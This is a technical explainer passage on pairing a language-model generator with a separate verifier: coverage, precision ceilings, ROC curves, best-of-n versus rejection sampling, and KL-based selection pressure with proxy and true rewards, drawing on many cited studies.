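# Splitting the Work Between a Generating Model and a Separate Verifier

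## What does it mean to split work between a generator and a verifier?

A language model builds its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Splitting the work between a generator and a verifier exploits that variation. The generator, a language model, produces several candidate answers to one prompt. The verifier, a separate checker, judges them, and the system uses those judgements to choose a single answer to submit. The approach took its present form in 2021 and has since become a standard way to get better answers from a model without retraining it. It uses more computation per question, and how much that extra computation improves the answers depends heavily on the verifier.

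The generator answers the same prompt n times, with fresh randomness each time, to produce n candidates. The verifier gives each candidate a verdict (accept or reject) or a score, and a selection rule uses the verdicts or scores to choose one candidate to submit. The rest are discarded, so 99 wrong candidates out of 100 do no harm as long as the rule picks the correct one.

### Verifiers and selection rules

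A verifier can take many forms. Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows in a proof written in a formal language. A reward model is a language model trained further to output a score for an answer's quality. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model instructed to assess the candidate. The survey *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) also lists hand-written rules, which take little compute but are brittle. For example, a rule that compares strings will reject "120 minutes" where the answer key has "2 hours". Most of these verifiers judge only the finished answer, while process verifiers judge each step leading to it.

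Verifiers differ greatly in how reliable their positive verdicts are. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call a proof checker an oracle, since a proof that passes is correct. Unit tests and prompted judges are imperfect verifiers, because some wrong answers pass.

Three selection rules recur in the literature. Best-of-n draws n candidates and submits the one with the highest score, even when every candidate is bad. Rejection sampling draws candidates until the verifier accepts one, then submits it. It can stop early, but it can also reach its sampling limit and return nothing. Majority vote submits the most common final answer among the candidates and uses no verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoning that correct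 solutions tend to reach the same answer even by different routes, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The rule needs final answers that can be compared and counted, so it suits sums and multiple-choice questions better than essays or programs. Because counting votes takes almost no compute, majority vote is also the baseline that any verifier ought to beat.

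### Two factors

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the success of such a system as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is chosen, given that it exists)

If several candidates are correct, choosing any of them counts. The identity is exact, since no selection rule can submit a correct answer that the generator never produced. The probability that at least one of n candidates is correct goes by the name of coverage, or pass@n, and it sets an upper limit on what any verifier can achieve. The generator controls coverage. The verifier controls the chance that a correct candidate, once there, becomes the submission. (The separation is not perfectly clean: a generator that gets one answer in ten thousand right hands its verifier a much harder search than one that is right half the time.)

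In an early measurement, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex models on 164 short programming problems, each with a handful of unit tests. One version solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems, a figure called coverage. When the researchers instead submitted only the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, they solved 44.5%. This selection rule therefore found a correct program for about 57% of the problems where one existed among the samples. The 77.5% is an upper limit that a user would not have seen in practice, because the same tests both picked and graded the programs.

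### Coverage on one problem and on many

Take one problem and let p be the probability that a single sample solves it. A sample fails with probability 1 − p. The samples are independent, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

On any one problem, then, the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially. Chen and colleagues print three of their problems, on which Codex's success rates are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Putting those rates into the formula gives the following.

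| | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 90% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| p = 0.17 | 17% | 84% | >99.9% |
| p = 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |
| Formula applied to the average p | 36% | 99% | >99.9% |

The last two rows agree at one sample and then diverge. Averaging p before applying the formula treats the three problems as equally hard, which makes the extra samples look far more useful than they are. Most of them go to a problem the model already solves or to one it will hardly ever solve. With more than one sample, coverage is concave in p, so an uneven set of problems always has lower coverage than an even set with the same average p.

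The error is just as large on real benchmarks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves a problem from the MATH collection of competition problems 27% of the time on average. For ten tries, the formula gives 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. Iyengar computed coverage from each problem's measured success rate and got 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. The other 84 make up 66%, so with ten tries the model is already close to solving all the problems it can solve without many more tries.

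How much larger budgets help depends on how many very hard problems there are. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined why failure falls exponentially on each problem but often only as a power of n across a whole benchmark. They proved that the concentration of problems with p close to zero accounts for the difference. If the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), the share of unsolved problems falls in proportion to n^(−b). Doubling the number of samples therefore halves the unsolved share when b = 1, but reduces it by only about a fifth when b = 0.3.

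Coverage can also mislead because it counts lucky guesses. On a question with four options, blind guessing reaches 94% coverage in ten tries, even though it requires no skill at the task. Coverage is more informative when there are many possible answers, as there are for programs and proofs.

### From ranked school maths to ten thousand samples

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the trained verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems, and briefly trained a GPT-3 model on it to serve as the generator. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. The researchers marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system submitted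 the one with the highest predicted chance of being correct.

A generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a single 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so the gain was about the same as from making the model thirty times larger. The smaller models needed more computation, however, because writing and checking 100 solutions at 6 billion parameters takes very roughly seven times the arithmetic of one answer from the large model. Wang and colleagues list scores for the large model of 35% without a verifier and 55% with one.

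Several problems that later researchers worked on already appear in this paper. With too few training problems, the verifier did not help. Some solutions reached the right number through faulty reasoning, and the training labels counted them as correct. A large generator with a small verifier did better than the reverse, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier was often relying on coarse cues rather than really checking the work. Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400, then began to fall.

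Three years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, raised the number of samples much further, to 10,000 per problem. Coverage kept rising for almost every model and task they tried. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, an open DeepSeek model rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. The projects' own tests again both selected and graded the answers, so the 56% is coverage.

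MATH has no such tests, and accuracy there barely rose with coverage. The coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, all but two of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the correct answers by majority vote, by best-of-n with a reward model, and by a vote weighted with the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, reusing the released samples, puts the plain majority vote near 43%. In Brown and colleagues' figures, coverage grew by almost a fifth, but the chance of picking a correct candidate where one existed fell from 49% to 42%, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

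Majority voting misses the additional problems that enter coverage at 10,000 samples because the model gets them right only a few times in thousands, too rarely to outvote a common wrong answer. A verifier could in principle still identify these correct answers, since it evaluates each candidate on its merits. When Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems, they found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, but the reward model they used mostly failed to detect it.

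The models in both studies are now outdated. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, correctly answers 94.4% of a 500-problem subset of MATH at the first attempt. There is still a gap between what a generator can produce and what a selection rule can find, though its size varies a great deal.

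### How a verifier errs

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose a user wants a program that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the verifier consists of three unit tests, all using lists of odd length. The generator writes ten programs, four correct and six wrong. Three of the correct programs pass, but the fourth exceeds the time limit and fails. Two of the wrong programs also pass because they return the middle element of the sorted list, which is right for odd lengths but usually wrong for even ones.

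The true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here two of six, or 33%. A random pick is correct 40% of the time from all ten programs and 60% of the time from the five that passed. That 60% is the precision ceiling, the limit that accept-or-reject selection approaches on this problem as the generator writes more programs.

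Real test suites sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. Brown and colleagues ran the official correct solutions in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, through the official tests and found that some of these solutions failed for 35 of 122 problems. Rejecting a correct answer is usually less harmful than accepting a wrong one because, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, the generator can keep sampling until another correct answer passes. More sampling does not fix the error once the verifier has accepted a wrong answer.

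Where quality comes in degrees, the corresponding terms are "true reward" for the quality one wants and "proxy reward" for the verifier's imperfect score of it. For the median program, the true reward might be the share of all possible lists that a program handles correctly, and the proxy reward the share of the three tests that it passes. The program that returns the middle element has a proxy reward of 1 but, if half of all lists have even length, a true reward of not much more than one half. For essays or advice, the true reward depends on human judgement and is expensive to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators in its experiments, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts. Many papers still write "gold" for true reward.

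Comparing verifiers on the same candidates shows how much these errors matter. Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per problem from Llama 3.3 70B on the 500-problem MATH subset. The first sample was correct 78.0% of the time, and coverage was 98.6%. Majority vote reached 83.0%. A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models reached only 75.4%, which is worse than taking the first sample. A combination of verifiers from a pool of 33 reward models and prompted judges, weighted by their estimated accuracy, reached 93.4%, closing about three quarters of the gap between first-sample accuracy and coverage.

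The same method does not work equally well on every benchmark. Iyengar applied the combined scores to answers from an older Llama model and got 86–93% on the MATH subset, but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where a single call to one prompted judge did better. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on a subset of GPQA with their own candidate answers, so how well the method works is unsettled even on this one benchmark. What determines how much of the gap between a generator's accuracy and its coverage a verifier can recover?

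## When does an accept-or-reject verifier help, and where does its help stop?

For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, three numbers settle the matter on any one problem: the generator's accuracy p, the verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR). Suppose the generator draws n independent candidates and the system submits one of the accepted candidates at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. The chance that a given candidate is correct and passes is

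a = TPR·p

and the chance that it passes at all, rightly or wrongly, is

s = a + FPR·(1 − p)

The system submits something unless all n candidates fail the check, which happens with probability (1 − s)^n. Whatever it submits is correct with probability a/s, and because the candidates are independent, that share is the same whether the verifier accepts one of them or fifteen. Multiplying the two gives a formula that Iyengar proves exactly:

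P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Rejection sampling with a limit of n draws follows the same formula, since the first accepted candidate is as likely to be correct as any later one. Extra samples raise only the second factor, which approaches 1. The first factor, the precision ceiling, does not depend on n.

The table covers a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates, first on a problem the generator solves 20% of the time and then on one it solves 2% of the time.

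| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | No limit on n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2: coverage | 20% | 59% | 97% | 100% |
| p = 0.2: success, FPR 0.1 | 18% | 48% | 69% | 69% |
| p = 0.02: coverage | 2% | 8% | 28% | 100% |
| p = 0.02: success, FPR 0.1 | 1.8% | 6% | 13% | 16% |
| p = 0.02: success, FPR 0.01 | 1.8% | 7% | 24% | 65% |

On the easier problem, the verifier lowers accuracy at one sample because it rejects a tenth of the correct answers and there is no second candidate to fall back on. With four samples, it more than doubles the generator's accuracy. By sixteen, accuracy has almost reached its ceiling, 28 points below coverage, and further sampling adds little.

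The harder problem has a much lower ceiling with the same verifier. Out of every thousand candidates, 20 are correct and 980 are wrong, so the verifier passes 18 correct answers and 98 wrong ones, which puts the ceiling at 16%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 removes most of those 98 and raises the ceiling to 65%. Eliminating every false rejection instead would raise it only to 17%.

With four samples, the better verifier leads by only about one point, because few wrong candidates have had a chance to slip through. Iyengar proves that a verifier's false positives reduce success by at most n × FPR, so with a small budget the results are almost the same as if the verifier never passed a wrong answer.

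### Acceptance multiplies the odds

The ceiling is easier to work with in terms of odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives from Bayes' rule that

odds of correctness after acceptance = odds before × TPR/FPR

With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, acceptance multiplies the odds by nine. At p = 0.2 the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4, which is 69%. At p = 0.02 they go from 1:49 to 9:49, which is 16%. When the two rates are equal the factor is 1 and acceptance carries no information, however often the verifier happens to be right. A factor below 1 is still useful, as Aksu points out, because swapping the accept and reject verdicts turns it into a factor above 1. (A second check would multiply the odds again only if its errors were independent of the first one's, and Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*,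 argues that checks from one model family share blind spots.)

More sampling makes up for extra false rejections only if the false-positive rate falls by at least the same proportion as the true-positive rate. If a verifier becomes half as likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, the ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate stays the same. It then takes twice as many draws on average to get an acceptance, because that average is 1/s, where s is the chance that a draw is accepted. If only the true-positive rate falls, the ratio falls, and so does the highest accuracy that more sampling can reach.

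A strict verifier can therefore beat a lenient one even if it rejects many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, lists two verifiers near the extremes. A language-model judge has a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on the 500-problem MATH subset, while the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of correct ones. Acceptance by the judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 2.5, and acceptance by the reward model multiplies them by 30. For a generator that is right 20% of the time, the formula gives a ceiling of 38% with the judge and 88% with the reward model. The judge still does better with one or two candidates, because it is much more likely to accept something. The two are level at three candidates, and at sixteen the reward model leads by 80% to 38%. The comparison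 probably overstates the reward model's advantage, because its false-positive rate was measured on artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to reject than a generator's natural mistakes.

### Four ways to gain nothing

How much better is an accepted answer than an unfiltered one? Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse selection under a limit on how far it may move the answers away from the generator's own distribution. Where that limit does not bind, their result for accept-or-reject sampling rearranges to

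precision ceiling − p = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)/s

This difference is the verifier gain. It is zero when p = 0, because there is no correct candidate to find, and when p = 1, because every candidate is correct. It is also zero when TPR = FPR. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, any verifier that accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones has a ceiling above the generator's own accuracy.

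When a system gets only one attempt, adding a verifier lowers its success rate from p to TPR·p, unless the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The verifier gain describes only accepted answers, and with a single candidate the system often has none to submit. Iyengar measured this loss on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real bug reports, using a software agent's recorded attempts and a language model that judged each patch. The agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs with one attempt. Filtering that attempt through the judge at a fixed threshold of 0.5 lowered the figure to 25.1%, so the judge discarded nearly a quarter of the working patches. Iyengar's planning method uses a sample of marked patches to pick a threshold for each number of attempts. It chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one from four upwards. On average, its choices came within about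 a third of a point of the best thresholds in hindsight.

A system can avoid this loss by submitting some candidate even when the verifier rejects every one. The right choice depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

### A test with known error rates

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) set the verifier's error rates directly. OLMo-2, an open 1-billion-parameter model, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Hou used best-of-32 with a grader that compares each answer with the key, and weakened the grader by randomly flipping a chosen share of its verdicts. Another version checked only whether the response had the required format.

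| Selection rule | TPR/FPR | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | no false positives | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 9 | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | – | 45.5% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 2.3 | 28.7% |
| Format check only | close to 1 | 21.3% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 1 | 21.1% |
| No selection | – | 20.9% |

The perfect grader necessarily matched coverage exactly. Flipping 10% of the verdicts removed 43% of the possible gain, and flipping 30% made the verifier much worse than a majority vote. The format check was useless because it passed nearly everything. In a separate measurement on the GSM8K test questions with the same prompt, 94% of the model's responses had the right format, but only 18% were correct.

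The second row has the same error rates as the worked example and almost the same average generator accuracy. Yet the formula gives 69% for a problem with p = 0.2, and Hou measured 53%. The gap comes from uneven difficulty, which also limits coverage to 77%. Questions that the model rarely solves often yield no correct candidate, and when they do yield one, the precision ceiling is low.

As evidence about real verifiers the experiment has limits, since it used one small model and one easy benchmark. Random flips also strike all wrong answers alike, whereas a trained reward model tends to err on particular kinds of answer, and Hou leaves open how far the numbers carry over. (As a training reward, the grader with 10% of its verdicts flipped did no measurable damage.)

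### Unit tests that let wrong programs through

Stroebl and colleagues studied errors that nobody had planted. HumanEval is a set of programming problems that OpenAI used to test Codex, and HumanEval+ adds many more unit tests for each problem. They used the original tests as the verifier and the HumanEval+ tests as the standard of correctness, and did the same with another collection, MBPP. They gathered at least 200 programs per problem from most models on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then checked how many of those that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

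One wrong program that passed the original tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted each of them to an integer. The tests contained only integers, so they didn't expose the error. Other wrong programs failed on empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones.

The precision ceiling for these tests, meaning the share of passing programs that were actually correct, was lower for weaker models. For several of them, it was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, so they cannot catch up with GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, however many samples they draw. Most of the effect came from a minority of problems with poor tests, so the finding applies to thin test suites, not to unit tests in general.

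Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned 1 point, no program earned 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points. With no penalty, success never falls with more attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though the scoring ignored the computation used. When the penalty is high enough, it is best to make no attempts.

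Later attempts are worse because most easy problems have an accepted program after the first attempt, which leaves mainly hard ones. The generator's chance of solving any given problem stays the same on every attempt. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of problem, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama solves easy problems (58% of the total) 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time, one accepted on the second 58%, and one accepted on the third 42%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average.

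*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. The study grouped problems by how many samples the generator needed before the verifier accepted one, and human experts re-marked a subset of the accepted answers. The more samples a problem had needed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong. Language-model judges that re-marked the same answers underestimated the error rate. An accepted answer therefore deserves less trust when it follows hundreds of rejected samples than when it comes on the first attempt.

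How quickly success on a benchmark approaches its ceiling depends on how the false-positive rate varies between problems. Iyengar shows that if the rate exceeds some fixed value on every problem, the remaining shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, n. If many problems have rates close to zero, the shortfall may shrink only as a power of n, and success can keep rising slowly for thousands of samples. The public tests of CodeContests, a competitive programming collection, fit the second case because they let no wrong programs through on most problems, though they let a large share through on a few.

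### Stronger generators make more convincing mistakes

Iyengar reanalysed the programs and verdicts that Stroebl and colleagues had released, and found what at first looks like the opposite result. On HumanEval+, stronger generators had higher false-positive rates, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between single-attempt accuracy and false-positive rate was 0.97.

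The two findings use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed. The odds form reconciles them. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass the tests, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, acceptance multiplies the strong model's odds of being right by about 3 and the weak model's by about 67. Even so, 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's, because the strong model started from odds of 9:1 rather than 1:9.

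On HumanEval+, this is a reanalysis of the same data, not an independent replication. But Iyengar found the same ordering among three generators on CodeContests, after running about 80,000 programs. Part of the rise may reflect which problems remain. A strong model fails mainly on problems whose difficulty lies in unusual inputs, which a thin test suite tends to omit.

Language-model judges show a similar weakness. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 verifiers and found that the judges caught fewer errors as the generator improved. Weak generators make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones tend to carry an early mistake, such as a missed case, consistently through the rest of the argument, so the wrong solution still reads well. The pattern persisted with more capable models in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended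 mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at spotting errors in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the other two, stronger models.

For reward models, resetting the passing score for each generator fixes the problem, at least in the one comparison Iyengar made. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger share of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from Llama 3.1 8B. When Iyengar set the score separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. Anyone who replaces the generator therefore needs a new batch of marked answers to find the new passing score. A fixed test suite can't be adjusted this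 way, so improving it means writing better tests.

### From a verdict to a score

Any verifier that produces scores becomes an accept-or-reject verifier once someone chooses a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more correct answers and more wrong ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the verifier accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything. A score unrelated to correctness gives a straight diagonal between those corners.

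A line from the bottom left corner to any point on the ROC curve has slope TPR/FPR, the factor by which acceptance at that threshold multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. If the curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right, then raising the threshold never makes this line flatter, so it never lowers precision. A higher threshold does take more draws to get an accepted answer.

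Dorner, Chen and colleagues proved in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025; ICLR 2026) that, on a single question, the generator's accuracy and this curve determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-n, so no other property of the verifier affects it.

Their first comparison favours rejection sampling. If the curve is concave and some threshold makes rejection sampling use n draws on average, it does at least as well as best-of-n, which always uses exactly n. With a perfect verifier and p = 0.2, for example, rejection sampling needs five draws on average and always ends with a correct answer, while best-of-5 succeeds only 67% of the time because all five candidates can be wrong. Rejection sampling does better because it stops at the first correct candidate, so it can draw more than five times when the early candidates are wrong and still average five.

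Rejection sampling's advantage is in average compute. A single run may take many times the average, and the draws are hard to run in parallel because each depends on the verdict before it. Best-of-n uses a fixed amount of compute and can generate all its candidates at once. Mukherjee and colleagues report that their modified forms of rejection sampling work better when the selected answers must stay close to the generator's own distribution, and that best-of-n is preferable when that limit is loose.

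With unlimited computation the difference between the two methods disappears. Dorner and colleagues proved that both approach the same accuracy,

limit = m·p / (m·p + 1 − p)

where m is the slope of the ROC curve at the bottom left corner. This assumes that the curve is smooth there and starts at zero. If instead some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%. The expression is the precision ceiling again, with m in place of TPR/FPR. For rejection sampling, "unlimited" here means raising the threshold as well as drawing more samples; with the threshold held still, the earlier and usually lower ceiling applies.

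### Why the highest scores decide

The bottom left corner represents the strictest thresholds, so m compares how often correct and wrong answers receive the highest scores. Best-of-n with many candidates nearly always submits one of these top-scoring answers, so its success depends on the verifier's precision among them, and accuracy on ordinary candidates hardly matters.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 candidates from 0 to 10, and 200 of them are correct. Of the 240 that score at least 7, 160 are correct, so choosing randomly among them succeeds 67% of the time. Suppose also that 15 candidates score a perfect 10, and 9 of these are polished but wrong. As the number of sampled candidates, n, grows, a system that submits the highest-scoring one will almost always submit one of the tens, and its success rate will approach 40%. If 14 of the 15 were correct, it would approach 93%, even though the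 other 985 candidates would be nearly the same.

Iyengar proves the general version of this and notes that you have to measure whether precision at the highest scores is higher or lower than the average above a threshold. It was higher on the SWE-bench Verified data. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold Iyengar tried.

A trial with few candidates gives little information about the strict corner of the ROC curve, where almost nothing passes. With two candidates, Dorner and colleagues' formula for the gain over one candidate simplifies to p(1 − p)(2A − 1). Here p is the chance that a candidate is correct, and A is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Two verifiers with the same area therefore do equally well with two candidates, but their curves can have very different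 slopes at the strict corner. Rejection sampling with a small budget depends on the opposite end of the curve, where the threshold is lenient and nearly everything passes.

Dorner and colleagues proved that a verifier's best-of-n accuracy up to a given budget is not enough to forecast its accuracy at larger budgets. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any budget, two other verifiers can match its results as closely as one likes up to that budget, yet as n grows further, one's accuracy approaches 100% and the other's approaches zero. Concavity rules out the fall to zero, since it guarantees that accuracy does not decrease as n grows, but it still allows accuracy to approach 100%. The theorem covers what could happen when nothing more is known about the scores, and it does not show that typical verifiers diverge this much.

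The differences were milder in their experiments. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered questions from GSM8K and the 500-problem MATH subset. Larger models from the same family scored each answer five times from 0 to 10, and the scores were averaged. Rejection sampling beat best-of-n on both benchmarks when the two used the same average compute, but the gap closed as the number of samples grew. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at small budgets, and the larger verifier did better only at higher budgets.

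Marked answers help forecast best-of-n performance, but only if enough of them have top scores. Iyengar's prediction from such answers on SWE-bench Verified depended on a few extreme values. Replacing the observed tails of the score distribution with those of a bell curve changed an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7.

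## How much selection pressure does best-of-n apply, and how much reaches the true goal?

When a verifier gives scores, as it usually does for essays, summaries and advice, best-of-n raises the average proxy reward and usually also raises the average true reward, though by less. How much less depends on the verifier, the generator and how strong the selection is. Selection strength is usually measured by the KL divergence between the distribution of answers a system submits and the distribution its generator would produce without selection.

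### Selection pressure in nats and bits

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probability that the system submits each answer with the probability that the generator writes it in a single attempt. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the answers the system submits. It is zero when selection leaves these probabilities unchanged. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

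OpenAI's 2022 technical post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the simplest case, rejection sampling. The KL divergence from the generator's original distribution is minus the logarithm of the chance that the verifier accepts a single sample. If the verifier accepts a quarter of samples, each accepted answer becomes four times as likely, so the selection pressure is log2 4, or 2 bits.

Best-of-n does something close to picking from the top 1/n of the generator's answers, which suggests log n. That is slightly too high, because the winner is sometimes worse than the top 1/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the winner's distribution from ranks. Replace each answer's score by its percentile u, the share of the generator's answers that score lower. If no two answers tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of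 n candidates lies below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so the winner's percentile has density n·u^(n−1). Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by that factor, whose logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the winner, ln u averages −1/n, and so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With 16 candidates, the very best answers become 16 times as likely and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. Each further doubling of n adds only about one bit, so reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 candidates, a number that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used in one experiment.

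The formula does not depend on the verifier's quality, so ranking answers alphabetically applies exactly as much pressure as ranking them by merit. Divergence can also increase without any improvement. For example, a system that put every answer into capital letters would be very far from its generator and no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports a similar problem with using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning, which retrains the generator on the proxy reward, used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the measure works for comparing different values of n but not for comparing best-of-n with retraining.

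### When the formula overstates the pressure

Many papers treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n submits the better one unless all n draws produce the worse one. This can at most double the better answer's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

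The formula's error comes from drawing the same answer more than once. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The error at n = 16 is negligible for a long essay, where any exact text might have a probability below one in a billion, but for a multiple-choice letter it can be most of the formula's value.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same formula differently, by comparing the largest of n exponential random variables with a single one. The proof shows that the formula is still an upper bound when scores tie, and is exact when scores vary continuously and every answer has its own score. Ties are most extreme when the verifier only accepts or rejects. If it accepts a quarter of the answers, best-of-n with random tie-breaking can never apply more than 2 bits of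 selection pressure. As n grows, the pressure approaches that limit and accuracy approaches the precision ceiling.

### Few bits can still mean a large gain

There is also a limit on how much information the choice itself can carry. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, proved it for the choice between several training runs of a model, but the argument fits any fixed list of candidates. The choice is only a number from 1 to n, so it conveys at most log2 n bits about the verifier's judgements. (Written criticism sent back to the generator can carry more.)

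For 16 candidates, the limit is 4 bits, while the divergence is 2.65 bits. The divergence is smaller because it concerns only the submitted answer. An observer who sees all 16 candidates knows exactly which one the system picked, but if shown only the winner, the observer can't tell how much of its quality came from selection and how much from a lucky draw.

Neither number limits the improvement in quality. As Mao and colleagues point out, one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. If the two candidates are equally good, that bit doesn't improve quality at all. To estimate the improvement from the number of bits, one has to know how much the generator's answers vary in quality and how well the scores track that variation.

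### How much of the push reaches the true reward

The conversion is easiest when both rewards follow bell curves. Suppose that, across the generator's answers, true and proxy reward are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and measure each in standard deviations from its own average. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, split the true reward into two parts:

true reward = ρ × proxy reward + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

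The noise is itself standard normal and independent of the proxy reward, and the square root keeps the total spread at one standard deviation. Best-of-n looks only at the proxy rewards, so it has no way of favouring candidates with good noise or avoiding those with bad noise. The winner's noise is an ordinary random draw and averages zero. That leaves

expected gain in true reward = ρ × E[max of n normals]

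where the last term is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. It has no simple exact formula. For large n it approaches √(2 ln n), but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which tabulates exact values, shows how poor that approximation is in small samples. At n = 16 the exact value is 1.77 and the approximation gives 2.35, a third too much.

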